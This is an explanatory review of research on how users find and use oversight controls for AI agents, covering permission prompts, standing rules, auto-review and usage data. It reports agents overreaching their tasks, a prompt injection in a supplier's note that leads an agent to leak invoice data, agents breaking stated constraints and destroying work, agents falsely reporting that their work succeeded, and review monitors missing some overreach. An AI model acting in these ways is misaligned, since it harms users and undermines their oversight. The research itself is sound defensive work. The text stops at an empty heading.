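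The researcher records the screen and decides beforehand what will count as discovery, for example opening the panel and either restoring the file or explaining what the panel does. In the interview afterwards, the researcher moves from general questions to specific ones, asking first what the participant did about the missing price, then what else they could have done, and only then mentioning that the program can restore files. A participant who describes the panel in answer to the second question knew about it and chose another solution, so the researcher should not count them as having failed to discover it.

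Participants who did not know of the panel then get two minutes to find it, as a findability test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 participants discover the panel unaided and 45 of the other 70 find it once told it exists. A conventional test would have given a success rate of about 75%. The discovery rate is only 30%, and a good notice could raise it by roughly the difference of 45 percentage points. The remaining 25 people need the panel to have a better location or label.

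To find out what improves discovery, the researcher would randomly assign half the participants to each of two versions, perhaps one with a restore button beside the file list and one with the button inside a menu. Participants can discover the control only once, so each can try only one version, which makes such tests expensive. Usage records are better suited to studying people who might discover the panel in their third month, because a test session lasts an hour or less.

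### How much a small sample can tell

Expense keeps samples small, and small samples leave wide uncertainty. Suppose that 3 of 20 participants discover a control. The obvious estimate is 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n the number of participants and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, this becomes (0.246 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or about 5% to 36%. The true rate could plausibly be one user in twenty or more than one in three. The simpler formula found in many textbooks would give a range from about −1% to 31%, and a negative share of users makes no sense.

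| Participants who found the control | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2% to 47% |
| 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 14% to 69% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 39% to 82% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

The rows for eight people match the least-discovered Vizable features on first use, and the row for 16 matches Vizable's undo button. The intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the participants being graduate students who knew similar software. A larger sample of such students would not correct for that.

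Comparing two designs requires still more people. If 3 of 20 participants find a control in one version and 8 of 20 find it in another, the difference between 15% and 40% is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would occur about 16% of the time if the two versions were equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15% to 30% at the same level, a researcher would need roughly 120 participants per version.

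## Experiments on control, trust and approval

People who find a control may trust the tool more because of it and still use the control badly. If either happens, making controls easier to find would protect people less than designers hope. Researchers have studied how controls affect trust mainly with privacy choices and social media feeds, and how people use controls mainly with AI agents.

### Feeling in control and taking risks

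Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested whether people disclose more when they feel in control of their personal information. They told students at a North American university that their survey answers would become profiles on a new campus networking site. The 40 questions varied in intrusiveness, and students could skip any of them. They told 67 students that the site would publish every profile, and 65 that it would publish a random half. Random selection reduced students' control over publication, but it also halved the chance that anyone would read their answers. Despite this lower risk, the second group answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

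The lottery also halved the benefit of filling in a profile, so the second group may simply have cared less. Brandimarte and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. The gap was widest for intrusive questions, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they wrote in answer to open questions.

In a second experiment, with 200 students, some learned that faculty members could read the profiles too. This made them less willing to answer intrusive questions, but the effect was smaller when publication was certain. The researchers argue that people focus on the step they control, which is releasing the information, and pay less attention to what readers might do with it.

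It is debatable whether guaranteed publication counts as more control, since neither group had a setting to operate and some students may have disliked the lottery. A third experiment avoided this problem by giving participants more control instead of less, and the researchers report that it also supported their conclusion.

If the same thing happens with AI agents, switches for choosing which accounts an agent may read could lead users to connect more accounts than they otherwise would. The switches don't stop the agent from quoting a private message from a connected account in an email to somebody else. This is only a prediction, because nobody in these experiments used an agent.

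### Settings that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of posts but actually shuffled them. When the feed did not match what users had asked for, they often held themselves responsible.

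The effect may be small. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 762 people from a probability sample of US adults. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a dummy slider or no slider. The dummy slider raised satisfaction only slightly, much less than in the 2018 study, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users gave the same result.

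Hsu and colleagues also tested why a dummy setting might please people, including whether they like having a setting available even if they never touch it. Satisfaction rose only among participants who used the slider, which suggests that they expected it to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. This counts somewhat against the worry that merely seeing a control reassures people. However, participants chose whether to move the slider, so those who did may have been easier to please. Satisfaction with a feed is also a poor measure of trust in an agent, because a dull feed does the reader almost no harm.

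### Warranted and unwarranted trust

A control that works is a good reason to rely on an agent more. Let p now stand for the actual chance of a harmful action, L for the loss, and r for the share of that loss which the control prevents or reverses in the user's hands. The expected loss per task is then

p × L × (1 − r)

If the agent has a 5% chance (p) of causing a $500 loss (L) on each task, the expected loss without a control is $25 per task. An undo that recovers half of what the agent destroys reduces this to $12.50, so the user could delegate twice as many tasks without increasing the total expected loss. In general, if the undo recovers a fraction r of the loss, the number of tasks can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r).

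Trust becomes unwarranted when the user believes r is higher than it is. Someone who thinks the undo recovers everything might delegate three times as many tasks, raising the expected loss to $37.50, which is more than it was with no undo. The extra work might still be worth that much, but the user expects to lose nothing. With a dummy control, r is zero and every additional task adds the full $25 to the expected loss. Brandimarte and colleagues compare this kind of response to research suggesting that some drivers become more reckless when they wear seat belts.

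To separate the two kinds of trust, a researcher could give users of an agent a working undo button, a dummy one or none, and count the risky actions they let the agent take. Users would not be able to tell the two buttons apart at first, so equal reliance on them would prove little. Their behaviour after the dummy button fails once would be more informative. They might become more careful or blame themselves, as Vaccaro's participants often did.

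### Warnings, consent boxes and app permissions

Research on older software gives reason to doubt that people use a control well just because it is on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of it. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In a field experiment published in 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent boxes with little thought if the boxes resemble familiar boilerplate. But Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so inattention is not inevitable.

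Smartphone makers have since largely moved to asking for permission when an app tries to use a resource such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that this works on phones because an app needs only a handful of such resources. An agent may need many pieces of information for one request, and asking about each would cause the fatigue that phone users already know. Asking at installation doesn't suit agents either, because nobody can predict what an agent will need.

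Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs, so someone who ignores the first permission screen they ever see is inattentive rather than habituated. Clearer wording might help that person, while a user habituated by hundreds of prompts probably needs fewer of them.

Experiments on agents can provide little evidence about habituation, because they are short and tend to include many harmful requests. Usage records are a better source for approval rates in real work.

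### Per-action approval, auto-review and standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) compared three designs in a simulated day with an agent. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised the agent as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a requested ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the tasks the user had given.

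In the first design, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed each action first and either let it run or passed it to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Nothing was preselected. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

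| | Per-action approval | Auto-review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than auto-review (95% interval 3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants let most necessary actions through in all three designs, so per-action approval and auto-review did not block more overreach by blocking everything.

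Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too uncertain to rely on. Participants spent about 31 seconds setting the rules. If a second day went the same way, they would not have to set them again and would save about 45 seconds compared with approving every action, but the rules would still let more overreach through.

### Why the rules protected less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule defers the decision to a later approval prompt. Of the 245 overreach actions that the standing-rules group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Approvals at a prompt therefore accounted for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

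The standing-rules group did worse at the prompt, where participants denied 33% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with about 60% in the per-action group. If they had also denied 60%, the group would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the per-action group did.

| Overreach action | Approved, per-action approval | Approved, auto-review | Approved, "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
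| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, so many people may have seen it as help rather than overreach. The difference remains across the other six actions, for which participants approved 32% of prompts under per-action approval, 40% under auto-review and 61% under "ask" rules.

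Part of this gap comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so those who did were probably more permissive. But this cannot explain the difference in the final results, which include the actions that "never" rules blocked. Under standing rules, 60% of all overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

Yan's data do not show why people approved more. Setting rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger, much as control over publication seems to have made students less careful about who might read what was published. Participants may also have taken a prompt as a sign that the agent was behaving properly, since it was asking as they had told it to. Either explanation would make the control itself a cause of over-trust. Testing them would require an experiment that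 varied one feature at a time, and Yan's three designs differed in several.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for three of the four categories, because they contained both necessary actions and overreach, and participants did not know in advance what they would need. For example, a "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would not have blocked anything they needed. If everyone had chosen "never" for that category, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach, roughly the same as under auto-review.

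Participants with firm opinions did not always set firm rules. Before the task, participants had said what the agent should do in two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a participant in the standing-rules group answered "allow" to both examples in a category or "never" to both. They set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in nearly all the rest. Later, "ask" rules led the agent to request approval for 56 overreach actions that the participant had said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, which an "ask" rule allows, but it also lets a tired or agreeable user approve actions they object to.

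Despite these differences, participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs. A company that only asked customers whether they felt in control would not have found a problem with its permission settings.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, and offering narrower rules based on past approvals. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the tool could propose allowing those while still asking about new recipients. Yan did not test either idea.

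### Limits of the scripted day

Participants spent no real money, and the agent had no access to real messages. A participant might approve a $25 lounge pass in a simulation but refuse it in real life, or might be more suspicious in a study than on a busy morning. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how people respond after months of prompts.

Not all participants were randomly assigned, either. The standing-rules group was small at first, so Yan later added participants to that group alone. But among the 94 people who were randomly assigned at the start, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than per-action approval and 19.0 points less than auto-review. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although only 16 of these 94 people had standing rules.

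The automated parts worked better than users could expect in practice. The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so any that ran under auto-review had a participant's approval. A reviewer that missed some would have done worse. Yan had also checked in advance which rule applied to each action. In a separate test, a language model used the descriptions of 120 real tools to sort them into categories, and a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

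### Screens that explain consequences

People sometimes approve harmful actions because the approval prompt lacks the information they need. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so someone who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

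The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done, in order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Participants had to judge for themselves whether this broke the restriction.

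| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, participants approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

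More detailed screens take longer to read and lead people to refuse some legitimate requests, and these drawbacks matter more when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would prevent about 0.3 harmful approvals per thousand requests, while adding about 4.7 hours of reading and 58 refusals of legitimate requests. At Herley's $14.50 an hour, the reading alone would cost about $220 for each harmful approval prevented. That could be worth paying for bank transfers but not for renaming files, which is an argument for using the consequence screen only where mistakes are expensive or irreversible. The real benefit might be smaller, since people who almost never see a harmful request have little reason to keep reading closely.

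Hossain and colleagues also tested an enforced limit based on the same records, with no person involved. With the limit on, two agents carried out harmful actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52 and 58, and each completed four fewer of 120 legitimate runs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human decisions, because the tasks and the measure differ, but they suggest that people don't need to catch violations that software can recognise. However, the limit depended on a complete record of what the agent had done, and blocked far more legitimate work when parts were missing.

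### How an agent's mistakes affect permission

Wu and colleagues studied whether people become more cautious when an agent asks for information it does not need. They asked 205 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share with various tools. Participants could agree or refuse, either permanently or just once. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also requested unnecessary data.

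The mistakes made some participants more careful. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% in questions without mistakes to 25.6% in questions with them, while the share who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%. The rise could be partly an artefact, because only five questions had mistakes and fifteen did not, which left fewer chances to choose any particular answer when there were mistakes. But fewer chances should also have increased the share who never chose "never share", so the fall in that share is better evidence that people responded to the mistakes.

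Still, only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the items were necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged them unnecessary. Knowing that an agent is asking for too much therefore does not always lead people to refuse. These participants had answered questions about privacy beforehand and saw a warning with every permission decision, so people at home might share more.

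Wu's participants made lasting decisions more readily than Yan's. For necessary data, they chose "always share" or "never share" in about 45% of cases, while only 19% of the rules in Yan's study were "allow" or "never". Wu's questions were about a particular item and tool, such as travel dates for a booking service, while Yan's rules covered whole categories. People may therefore commit more readily when a rule is narrow. The comparison is loose, though, because Wu and colleagues told participants they were training an assistant, which encourages permanent answers.

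Wu and colleagues also built a model to spare users repeated decisions by predicting what each person would choose. It was right 85.1% of the time. The model learns from people's past decisions rather than from what each task required, so an accurate prediction for a user who habitually shares too much would repeat that mistake.

### Trust by type of task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, the students rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.10 after the agent had written and sent an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 after the other tasks. Their ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

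The students' caution did not simply rise with the stakes. Checking which version of an assignment to submit was the task with the highest stakes, yet it scored only 2.40 for wanting approval. In that task the agent only identified a file, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything. The email had already reached another person and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues think these differences together explain the gap in scores, but they note that the two tasks also differed in other ways.

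All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing a preview. One had explicitly told it to send the message and still thought it should have waited for a review. The drop in trust would probably have been smaller if the agent had shown a draft first. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so some of the reaction may have been surprise at seeing the agent act on its own for the first time.

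These ratings are encouraging for the idea, discussed earlier, that trust should distinguish between what a system does well and what it does badly, because students judged the agent task by task. But people who want an agent to ask them do not necessarily answer well. Yan's participants also wanted the agent to ask, and then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about.

### Controls that nobody had to look for

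None of these experiments measured whether users find the controls. In the studies by Yan, Hossain, Wu and Hsu, the controls were already on the screen, and the students who used OpenClaw had no approval control for sending email.

Yan's finding that 40% of overreach was blocked may not apply to users who find a page of standing rules on their own. Users who look for such a page are probably more cautious than average and might choose "never" more often, while those who don't open it depend entirely on the tool's defaults.

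One experiment could cover both steps. Half the participants would set their rules before the simulated day, as in Yan's study. The other half would start the day immediately, with the same rules page placed in a settings menu that nobody mentions. If most of the second group never opened the menu, comparing the groups would show how much protection is lost when users do not find the rules. The choices of those who did open it would show whether people who seek out a control also use it more firmly.

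## Usage records from deployed tools

Usage records follow people through their own work for months, which none of the experiments could do.

### Commands and defaults in ordinary software

People use a few commands constantly and most others rarely. Jensen Harris, who helped redesign Microsoft Office, reported in *No Distaste for Paste* (2006) that paste, save, copy, undo and bold made up about 32% of all command use in Word 2003. The data came from users who had agreed to share it with Microsoft. Undo is an override control, so such controls can become everyday habits. But people mostly use Word's undo to reverse a step they have just taken and seen go wrong, while people who delegate a task to an agent see fewer of the steps.

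The best-known figure on defaults has weaker support. In *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (2011), the usability consultant Jared Spool recalled asking people to email him the file in which Word stored their settings. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any settings. Automatic saving was off by default, and people who had left it off assumed that Microsoft had a reason. Spool also said that programmers and designers changed many more settings. He did not publish a sampling method, so the 5% is anecdotal. Another popular claim, that people never use 45% of a typical system's features, comes from a 2002 talk by Jim Johnson of the Standish Group, a consultancy. The 45% figure reportedly covered only four in-house applications, and it also lacks a detailed published method.

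Logs show when someone first used a command, but little about how they found it. The person may have heard about it from a colleague, searched the web or triggered it by accident.

### Permission settings in coding agents

Users of coding agents change their settings far more than Spool's figure suggests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had created a standing rule allowing some type of shell command. Shell commands can run programs or delete files. About 62% of users had either turned off all permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

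Many of these users are programmers, the group Spool described as an exception. They also have a stronger reason to change the default than Word users, because they may have to answer dozens of approval prompts a day. A Word user with automatic saving off notices nothing until the program crashes.

The 62% figure combines controls that differ greatly in how easy they are to find. Users see "don't ask again" while answering a prompt. But one way to turn off every prompt is to add an option to the command that starts the program, and users have to learn about that option somewhere else. The figure does not show how many users learned about it.

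Many of the standing rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case nearly everyone who made a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

### Auto-approve and experience

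Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main study of how these choices change with experience. It covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and that share passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. The study predates the release of auto-review, so no reviewing model stood in for the user.

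Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approve reflects growing trust. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people setting up the tool to suit their preferences. Some of them might have chosen auto-approve earlier had they known about it. The rise may also occur because cautious users stop using the tool, leaving bolder users in the experienced group.

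| Reading | What one person's record would show | If everyone saw the setting on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Growing trust | Auto-approve spreads to more tasks as good results accumulate | Newcomers' use changes little |
| Late discovery | Use jumps soon after the person learns of the setting, then levels off | Newcomers' use rises towards that of experienced users |
| Departure of cautious users | Use stays the same, but cautious people's records end early | Newcomers' use changes little |

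The smooth curve is only weak evidence that trust grows gradually. The average would also rise smoothly if each person switched abruptly but on a different date, and Anthropic's statistical smoothing would blur any remaining steps.

The whole rise in auto-approve use could be due to users discovering the setting late. In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen to match the rise, 45% of users would always choose auto-approve once they knew about it, and the share who knew grows from 45% to 90%. Use would then rise from about 20% to about 40% without any change in trust. A fifth of newcomers' sessions already ran on auto-approve, so at least some people found the setting very early, though a small group of very active newcomers could account for many of those sessions.

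Cautious users leaving could also explain it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 newcomers always use auto-approve, the other 800 never do, and nobody switches. If 60 of the 200 and 90 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, 40% of the experienced group will be auto-approvers. That requires auto-approvers to reach 750 sessions about 2.7 times as often as the others.

This can happen even if cautious users don't quit. The study appeared five months after the earliest of these accounts opened, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who stop to answer every prompt may get through fewer sessions, so many could still have been active but well short of 750.

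There is little direct evidence about users who stop using a tool altogether. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But "novice" there means unskilled at the task, not new to the tool, and someone who abandons one session may keep using the product.

People may turn off prompts because they are tired of answering them, without trusting the agent any more than before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links auto-approve to 80 of the 290 reports it examined, and explains that some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

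### Data that would separate the readings

Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions, so it could check the first 50 sessions of users who reached 750. If they already used auto-approve in about 40% of those early sessions, the rise happened because people who used it less stopped using Claude Code. If they used it in about 20%, the rise happened mainly because the same people changed their behaviour.

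To separate trust from late discovery, the company would need to know when each person first switched modes and, if possible, when the setting first appeared on their screen. Switching within minutes of seeing the setting suggests discovery, while switching weeks later, after many tasks without trouble, suggests trust. Switching in the middle of a long run of prompts would be consistent with fatigue.

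Making the setting more visible would be a stronger test, especially if the company did so for a random half of new users. If that half adopted auto-approve sooner and the other half eventually caught up, late discovery would explain the delay. The company would also need to count people who tried the setting and switched back, since more people will try a setting that is easy to see.

### The 93% approval rate and auto-review

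In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto-review in Claude Code under the name auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and argues that people who answer so many stop paying close attention. Users who wanted fewer prompts could either work in a sandbox, which takes effort to configure and blocks tasks that need the network, or turn off the checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, adds that frequent prompts prevent people from starting a large task and walking away.

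By August, Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97%. If both figures count the same thing, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. This could be because users were paying less attention, because the agent was behaving better, or because the group of users who still saw prompts had changed.

A high approval rate does not by itself show over-trust, because most prompts concern harmless actions. If a user should refuse 10 of 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, the approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all ten bad actions or none. If the user refused bad actions at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's paid testers, the 30 would include one or two.

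Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual commands. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference in rejection rates overstates the difference in attention.

The reviewing model makes mistakes too. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it let 17% run. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto-review is a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

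Data from real sessions also favour auto-review, but the comparison has limits. Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto-review. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

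On 14 August 2026, auto-review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans, unless a user or administrator had set another mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Since then, researchers can no longer infer from a session without prompts that the user chose the setting or even knows about it. To measure whether users find the setting, they now have to look for people who switch back to manual approval.

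The change may also be evidence of why people had turned prompts off. Anthropic said that users with a different default might see a one-time offer to switch to auto-review. Those who had turned off all prompts and accept the offer probably wanted fewer interruptions, not an unchecked agent.

### Whether more interruptions mean better supervision

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent, letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. If so, users who turn off permission prompts do not necessarily over-trust the agent. A person who watches the work and stops the agent when needed may protect a project better than one who approves 300 prompts without reading them.

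Part of the rise in interruptions may come from greater use of auto-approve. Users who see prompts can stop an action by refusing it, while users on auto-approve have to interrupt. If the only change were that auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions, and all sessions had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% otherwise to produce the published rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so harder tasks or closer monitoring probably contributed.

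Users mostly interrupt for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's own model, Claude, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions into groups. Of these, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but the categories don't show how many, or which dangerous actions finished while the user was looking elsewhere. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user can miss a whole turn during even a short break.

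Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To judge supervision from logs, researchers would have to identify the harmful actions in a sample of sessions and calculate what share users stopped in time.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check using open data from almost 18,000 sessions, collected from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%. Interruptions in Claude Code stayed stable over time. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because new users kept joining, so later sessions did not necessarily come from more experienced users.

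People objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they and the agent wrote it together. But the agent-written code introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the jointly written code. An automated scanner counted the flaws, and the projects may have differed. Even so, counting objections is a poor way to measure protection against undetected flaws.

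### What users correct

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what developers object to. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. A language model picked out 16,118 episodes in which the agent's work departed from what the developer had asked for or intended. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and accepted 93%.

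In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated. Some of these constraints concerned style or procedure, while others were meant to prevent destructive commands. Because the episodes include only visible failures, the figure does not measure how often an instruction such as "don't delete anything" fails. It does show that broken instructions account for a large share of developers' complaints.

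In 23% of episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. People who rely on the closing message for oversight would be misled in such cases. Overreach accounted for 10% of episodes. Developers had taken over in 13% of the overreach episodes that visibly ended, compared with 5.5% across all types of failure. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking undo is easier than telling the agent what to reverse.

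In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to developers was extra effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly after the agent crossed an explicit limit on its actions. In one, it rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work.

The study found that 91% of resolutions visible in the logs required the developer to push back, but only 1,504 episodes, 9% of the total, had a visible resolution. The method also makes a high figure likely, because an episode counted only if the developer objected. The count would miss most mistakes that an agent fixed unprompted, and those that a developer repaired by hand without comment. Developers who trust the agent too much to check its work may produce no episodes, so their records can look like those of people whose agent made no mistakes.

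Failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. This adds to Bainbridge's irony about reliable machines, because the agent's own summary may conceal a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Who holds the records

Vendors hold most of the data on permission settings. Outside researchers depend largely on sessions published by developers who are early adopters working on public projects. Anthropic can follow ordinary accounts from their first session, but it studies a product it sells, relies on its own model to classify much of the behaviour, and, for privacy reasons, cannot read the underlying conversations.

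Independent records can differ from a developer's own. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. In the open logs, Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two results might disagree because the users differed or because the teams counted questions differently, but outsiders cannot test this without Anthropic's data.

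A vendor could allow some of that testing without releasing anyone's conversations. It could publish how many sessions pass before people first change modes, how many of them later change back, and how often people refuse or interrupt actions in each mode, with separate figures for accounts that later went inactive.

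## Surveys and interviews with users

Researchers usually can't learn why people turn off permission prompts, or whether they knew of an alternative, without asking them. They have put such questions mainly to software developers who use agents and to members of the public who use chatbots.

### How developers say they handle prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the recurring answers to build a survey, which 115 practitioners took. When asked whether they had noticed agents requesting permission before acting, eight said no and left the survey, so the figures on permissions describe the other 107.

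The eight people may have overlooked the prompts or never seen any. An employer could have set their tool to run without asking, and auto-review became the default in Claude Code during the study. Either way, the later answers leave out the people who had seen the least of the controls.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
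| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

At least 24 people must have said they pay close attention without saying that they read requests carefully. Those answers may be consistent, since some respondents look only at the named file or the command and might well call that close attention. About three quarters also said they check requests to write, delete or gain administrator rights more carefully than other requests. That is a sensible way to save effort if users can recognise a dangerous request at a glance, but the harmless-looking file name in Hossain's experiment shows how a glance can mislead.

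Interviewees gave different reasons for approving requests. One practitioner said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike, and a few paid less attention because a sandbox confined the agent. A company's records would show all of these responses as approvals, like the 93% that Anthropic counted. But fewer prompts would help the first practitioner more than the users with a sandbox, who may already be adequately protected.

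### Confidence and understanding

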